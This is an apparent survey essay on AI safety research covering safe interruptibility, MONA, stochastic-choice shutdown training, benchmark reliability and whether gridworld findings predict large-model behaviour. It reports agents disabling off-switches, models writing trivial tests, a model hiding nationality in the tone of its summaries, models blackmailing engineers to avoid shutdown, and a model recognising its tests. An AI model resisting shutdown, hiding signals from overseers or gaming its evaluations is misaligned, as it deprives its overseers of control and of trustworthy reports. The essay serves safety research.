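- Sarsa uses the next action the robot really takes. Its targets average 0.9 × (10 + 2)/2 = 5.4, so the robot learns to take the detour.

Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not. A simple change fixes this by having Sarsa's update use the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

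The records of the agent's actions also have to be correct. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that when the interruption tile overrode Rainbow's move, the agent learned from the forced action instead of the one it had proposed. Otherwise, it would have learned that its own move often fails at that tile.

The result gives little reason to think that language models trained with PPO and similar methods are safely interruptible. Like Sarsa, these methods learn from the actions they actually take, so an interruption that lowers the reward can teach the model to avoid interruptions. A2C, from the same family, learned to press the button. Leike and colleagues say that simple changes can sometimes make such algorithms safely interruptible, but Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, say the approach does not work with policy gradient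 methods.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) instead proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps receiving reward as if it had not been interrupted. The agent then loses no reward from interruption, whichever learning algorithm it uses, but the simulation has to be convincing.

Even a perfect learning rule only ensures that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an argument by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. Under that assumption, they can construct a new situation in which most of those goals would not favour shutdown.

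A model can also appear interruptible by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.3 in the interruption task, but Çağatan and Zhao found that it had wrongly treated the interruption tile as an object to collect and moved onto it.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer doesn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting the gap. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

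A MONA agent learns only from the immediate reward plus an approval score, rather than from the whole return. An overseer sets this score by predicting how useful the action will be, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can learn a long plan if the overseer recognises the value of each step, but it gains nothing from setting up a later trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

The smallest test is a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1, each step costs 0.01, and the run ends once the camera sees a box go in. For example, pushing in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes in 30 steps would earn 1.70. Agents that optimised over long horizons learned to block the camera. With good approval scores, the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added heavy noise to the approval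 scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

Farquhar and colleagues then trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two two-step tasks. In the first, the model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to trivial tests and bad programs. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

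In the second task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow does so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. MONA scored roughly as high as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality in the applications did not affect its results.

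The approval score must not depend on real outcomes. When the researchers based it on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals returned. MONA can't prevent one-step hacks, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test answers. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to expert players.

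### Choosing at random when to shut down

Thornley and colleagues want an agent that is neutral about when it shuts down but does its work well until then. Their grids contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agent should press the button half the time and collect as many coins as it can in either case.

It plays the same grid repeatedly without remembering earlier runs. For a coin of value c, the reward in run i is

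λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length, and k is the number of possible lengths. Dividing by m, the most coins the agent could collect in a run of this length, makes short and long runs equally attractive. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first run was long. In the second run, another long run multiplies the reward by 0.95, while a short one multiplies it by 1.05. The agent therefore gets more reward by varying its run lengths, but without memory it can vary them only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward is perfectly neutral and collects every coin available for the length it chooses.

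*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested them on 200 grids absent from training. A later version of the paper tested two 8-billion-parameter language models on written scenarios. In the table, neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is at most 1 when there are two lengths. Usefulness is the share of available coins or points the agent collects. The first number in each pair is from a grid agent given ordinary training or a language model before it was trained with the method.

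| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table, one grid | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Network trained with PPO | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.00 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 1.00 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time. The language models did better, but their task was simpler, since they only had to pick one of four labelled options.

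The theory predicts that a neutral agent won't give up anything to change its chances of shutting down, just as someone who is happy to decide by tossing a coin has no reason to pay to bias it. This matters because nobody wants a deployed agent to decide at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues acknowledge that the full argument is somewhat speculative.

The later experiments tested this prediction with scenarios in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for any given length. Training reduced the average probability of delaying shutdown from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. In an earlier test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the rate of influencing a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%. That is weaker evidence because choosing randomly between the two options would produce a rate of about 50%.

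In control scenarios where influencing shutdown would have improved the score for every length, Qwen favoured doing so, as the theory predicts, but Llama had become reluctant to do it as a side effect of the training.

### Grid-world methods on the four tests

AUP, MONA and stochastic-choice training run with neural networks, and the last two also run with language models. MONA needs an overseer who can judge each step, and stochastic-choice training needs repeated runs of the same task and a rough estimate of the best possible score. The simple form of relative reachability is limited to small environments. Safe interruptibility carried over to Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, but not to A2C.

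The theorems guarantee less for trained networks. AUP's bound assumes exact values, which SafeLife agents only estimate. Tabular Q-learning has a convergence proof that Rainbow lacks. MONA's theorem covers neural networks, but it describes only what training gives the agent an incentive to do. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model could still carry out a multi-step hack for other reasons, such as habits from earlier training. The theorem about stochastic choice describes the best policy, and the grid networks performed well below that policy.

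AUP has the most informative comparison with a simple baseline, and the result is mixed. In two of the three static tasks, the fixed penalty for any change caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. For safe interruptibility, an obvious alternative is to discard interrupted runs from the training data, but if people interrupt an agent mostly when it is doing badly, this would leave its mistakes out of training. MONA beat ordinary training with the same rewards, though a developer who noticed the trivial tests could instead have started rewarding better ones. Cullen and colleagues have yet to compare their method with alternatives such as Constrained Policy Optimization.

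The experiments all used grids, games and artificial language tasks, so they provide no evidence of deployment. Farquhar and colleagues advise against training today's systems with MONA because they think the current risks are too small to justify the loss of performance. They recommend better monitoring first and intend MONA for future systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

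## What small experiments have predicted about large models

Researchers built most of the grid tasks to expose one problem at a time. People disagree about whether results from such toy tasks predict how larger systems will behave. The question is now partly testable, because some of the early results are almost a decade old.

### What a toy task can establish

Leike and colleagues regard their grids as "minimal safety checks". They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in them is "also unlikely to behave safely in real-world, safety-critical environments", but they note that a test suite "can only point out the presence of a problem ...".

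A language model's failure in a gridworld is weak evidence that it would fail at a real task, because a bare grid leaves out clues that a real task would contain. Coding agents stopped exceeding their permissions once the requests stated the limits. Similarly, a model that pushes an unexplained box into a corner may lack information, and might still be careful around a vase.

A common objection is that toy tasks have the structure that a method exploits. SafeMDP, for example, explored Martian terrain safely because its height varies smoothly, whereas the safety of text does not. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, make a similar complaint about simulated robots and advise researchers to report a wide range of tasks and "not only pick those which show a novel work outperforming other methods".

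Researchers also value toy tasks for isolating a cause. Leike and colleagues write that simplicity "limits confounding factors in experiments". But finding a cause in a small system doesn't show how strong its effect will be in a large one. The two-state example of diverging value estimates correctly identified a source of instability in deep Q-networks, but the estimates didn't diverge without limit in any of the Atari runs.

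### Rankings that change with the task

Most claims for a safety method are that it did better than its rivals on some set of tasks. These rankings are unstable in deep reinforcement learning, even when the size of the system stays the same.

Henderson and colleagues trained PPO, TRPO, DDPG (which learns from stored experience) and ACKTR (a relative of TRPO) on four simulated bodies. The table gives average returns.

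| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | PPO | TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 3,043 | 1,254.5 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,715 | 2,965 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 2,926 | 3,072 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 107 | 214 |

The algorithms' ranking on HalfCheetah is exactly reversed on each of the other tasks. Some adjacent ranks are too close to separate, but the 95% confidence intervals for DDPG and TRPO do not overlap on any task. Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's success on HalfCheetah to that body's stable dynamics. On a less stable body such as Hopper, the noise that DDPG adds to explore can cause sudden failures. A paper that tested DDPG only on HalfCheetah would have reported accurate results but badly misled readers about how it performs on the other tasks.

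An agent can also score well without learning the intended behaviour. On Swimmer, it can earn about 130 by curling up and flailing, so PPO may have scored 107 without swimming.

Results also depend on the implementation and the network size. With the same settings, three implementations of TRPO scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. The lowest-scoring implementation on HalfCheetah scored highest on Hopper. Changing PPO's policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units cut its return on Hopper from 2,790 to 61. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues, who concluded that code-level details explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO.

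### Rankings that change with the seed

A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO on HalfCheetah with ten seeds and identical settings, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked like those of different algorithms (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the groups will differ much more in some splits than in others, so this result is better evidence of what an unlucky split can do than of what usually happens. Still, according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

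Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much scores vary between training runs on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller samples from those runs to simulate typical comparisons. Reliable median scores required roughly 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used 3 or 5. Even with 100 runs each, two experiments with the same algorithm could differ by 20%.

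The published ranking of CURL above an algorithm called DER depended on how they were scored. CURL's result was the maximum over evaluations instead of performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result.

Five runs on each of about 50 Atari games at the standard length take over 1,000 days of GPU time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the scores and needs fewer runs for a stable result. This is sensible for comparing typical performance, but a safety researcher may care most about the worst scores, which it leaves out.

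Results still vary between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of PPO's runs failed. The usual summary, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, gave a range that excluded the failed runs' scores. At that failure rate, a researcher who uses three seeds has a 34% chance of seeing no failures, and one who uses five has a 17% chance.

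Constrained Policy Optimization ranked first in 2017 but last among the constrained methods in 2019. Harder tasks contributed to the drop, but it is less surprising given that a change of task, code or settings can reorder even algorithms that have no safety constraint. A ranking from a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the ranking on a large one.

### Reward hacking in 2017 and 2025

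Small experiments have predicted how large models fail better than they have predicted how methods rank. One of the 2017 gridworlds rewards the agent for tomatoes that appear watered, and stepping on one square makes them all appear watered. A2C and Rainbow both learned to use that square instead of watering the plants. In the 2025 experiments that introduced MONA, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write trivial tests for its own programs. In both cases, the agent could influence the measurement that determined its reward, and doing so was easier than doing the job.

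Leike and colleagues gave a reason to expect this kind of failure to persist. They separate robustness problems, where the agent loses reward by failing, from specification problems, where it gains reward by failing. An agent that keeps falling into lava loses reward, so a better learning algorithm should fix that. But "a faulty reward function does not incentivize the agent to correct it". A more capable agent should therefore get better both at avoiding the lava and at finding the square that makes the tomatoes look watered.

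The researchers designed both loopholes, however, so the pair shows that a larger model will exploit such a loophole, but not how often one occurs in ordinary training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cases that nobody designed, in which Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Not all such incidents are reward hacking, and the causes need investigating case by case.

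### Goal misgeneralisation within one year

An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers wanted, because both aims fitted the training data. Agents can also fail by losing their competence. When Leike and colleagues shifted the bridge over a lava lake by one square, Rainbow's average return fell to −72.5 and A2C's to −78.5. The agents headed straight for the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole run. Because they were no longer competent, we can't tell from this test which goal they had learned.

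The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin.

Later that year, Rohin Shah and colleagues reported a similar error in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They prompted it with examples of evaluating an expression after requesting the values of its unknown letters. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still produced a needless question first. Every example had included both asking questions and finding the answer, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end had always occurred together in the game.

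The parallel between CoinRun and Gopher is real but limited. Gopher's habit of asking needless questions came from a prompt rather than from reinforcement learning, and it does no harm, so it would be an overstatement to say that the CoinRun results predicted dangerous behavior.

### The same symptom from a different cause

A third pair of results is more alarming, but the two match less closely. In the 2017 grid, A2C learned to press a button that disabled its off-switch. In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, given fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

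In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour in Claude 4, as it had rewarded A2C for pressing the button, but came to doubt it. They think safety training left a gap because it consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do.

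Their evidence is indirect but fairly good:

- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- Training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness lowered the rate further instead of raising it.

If they are right that the model picked up the habit from science fiction, someone who worked only from the grid experiments could have guessed the symptom but would have got the cause and the remedy wrong. Q-learning's indifference to interruptions would not correct a habit learned from stories.

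### Training on the test

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the behaviour. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The obvious remedy was to train on thousands of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
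| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Explaining the reasons helped a great deal, and by this measure training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios worked as well as training on 3 million tokens of advice. But the test-like scenarios did not improve results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in those audits, even though its training text was ordinary conversation in which the assistant had no tools and no decision of its own to make.

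Unfamiliar material alone did little to reduce misaligned behaviour. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, barely below the starting rate.

A low rate of misbehaviour on a test can be misleading when a model's training resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on such scenarios. The speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* also recalls that Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be "just 0% misaligned" in Anthropic's tests, but had recognised when it was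 being tested. A developer with only the test score could not have told whether training had fixed the model's behaviour or the model had recognised the test.

The evidence for the broader remedies also has gaps. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that training were also aimed at harmlessness. Reinforcement learning for coding or office work might erode those benefits. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, another study of remedies, acknowledges that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

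Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and say they lack "systematic evidence about how these methods scale". They have applied the methods to every released Claude model from Opus 4.5 onward and observed improvements in those models, but their training also changed in other ways. As of December 2026, Lindsey's team at Anthropic still considers poor generalisation a frequent problem in alignment training, where attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations.

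### Whether failures really transfer better than fixes

On this evidence, demonstrations of failure have held up better in large models than demonstrations of a fix, partly because one bad run proves that a failure is possible, while a fix has to work in untested situations. Even after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, since a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time.

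This logic applies only within one system, though. Neither a failure nor a success in a gridworld guarantees the same result in a language model. People tend to say that a failure has carried over if it turns up in any large model, but that a fix has carried over only if it works in nearly all of them. They will also write about the model that shows the failure. If 20 models each independently have a 5% chance of showing a failure found in a toy experiment, the chance that at least one shows it is 64%.

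Selective reporting also exaggerates the difference between small and large experiments by inflating the small-scale results. Suppose ten equally good methods get three runs each, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. The best of the ten will typically look about 18% better than it is. When another team tests it on a larger task, the advantage disappears, and the method appears not to have scaled when it was never better than the others. Henderson and colleagues noted that it was "not uncommon" for papers to report only the best few of several runs. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs to reduce the variance. This had little effect on their conclusion, because the remaining agents still ignored the safety problems, but the same step in a paper about a remedy could have hidden the runs in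 which the remedy failed.

Researchers also choose which failures to pursue. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". Such results can still be accurate, but their prominence doesn't show how common the behaviour is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

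Selective reporting probably doesn't explain everything. Anthropic had a strong incentive to announce that training on test-like scenarios had solved the blackmail problem, yet its own researchers reported that the improvement was narrow. Leike and colleagues' argument about faulty rewards also gives a reason to expect reward hacking to persist as learning algorithms improve, regardless of what gets published. It gives no such reason for failures of competence, and the lava result may well not hold for larger models.

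The asymmetry between failures and fixes is therefore probably real for failures of specification, though smaller than the published record suggests. To measure it, researchers would need to list failures and fixes before running the large experiments, judge both by the same standard, and publish every result. The 2017 grids come closest to such a list because their problems were described years before anyone gave a language model tools, but they cover only failures.
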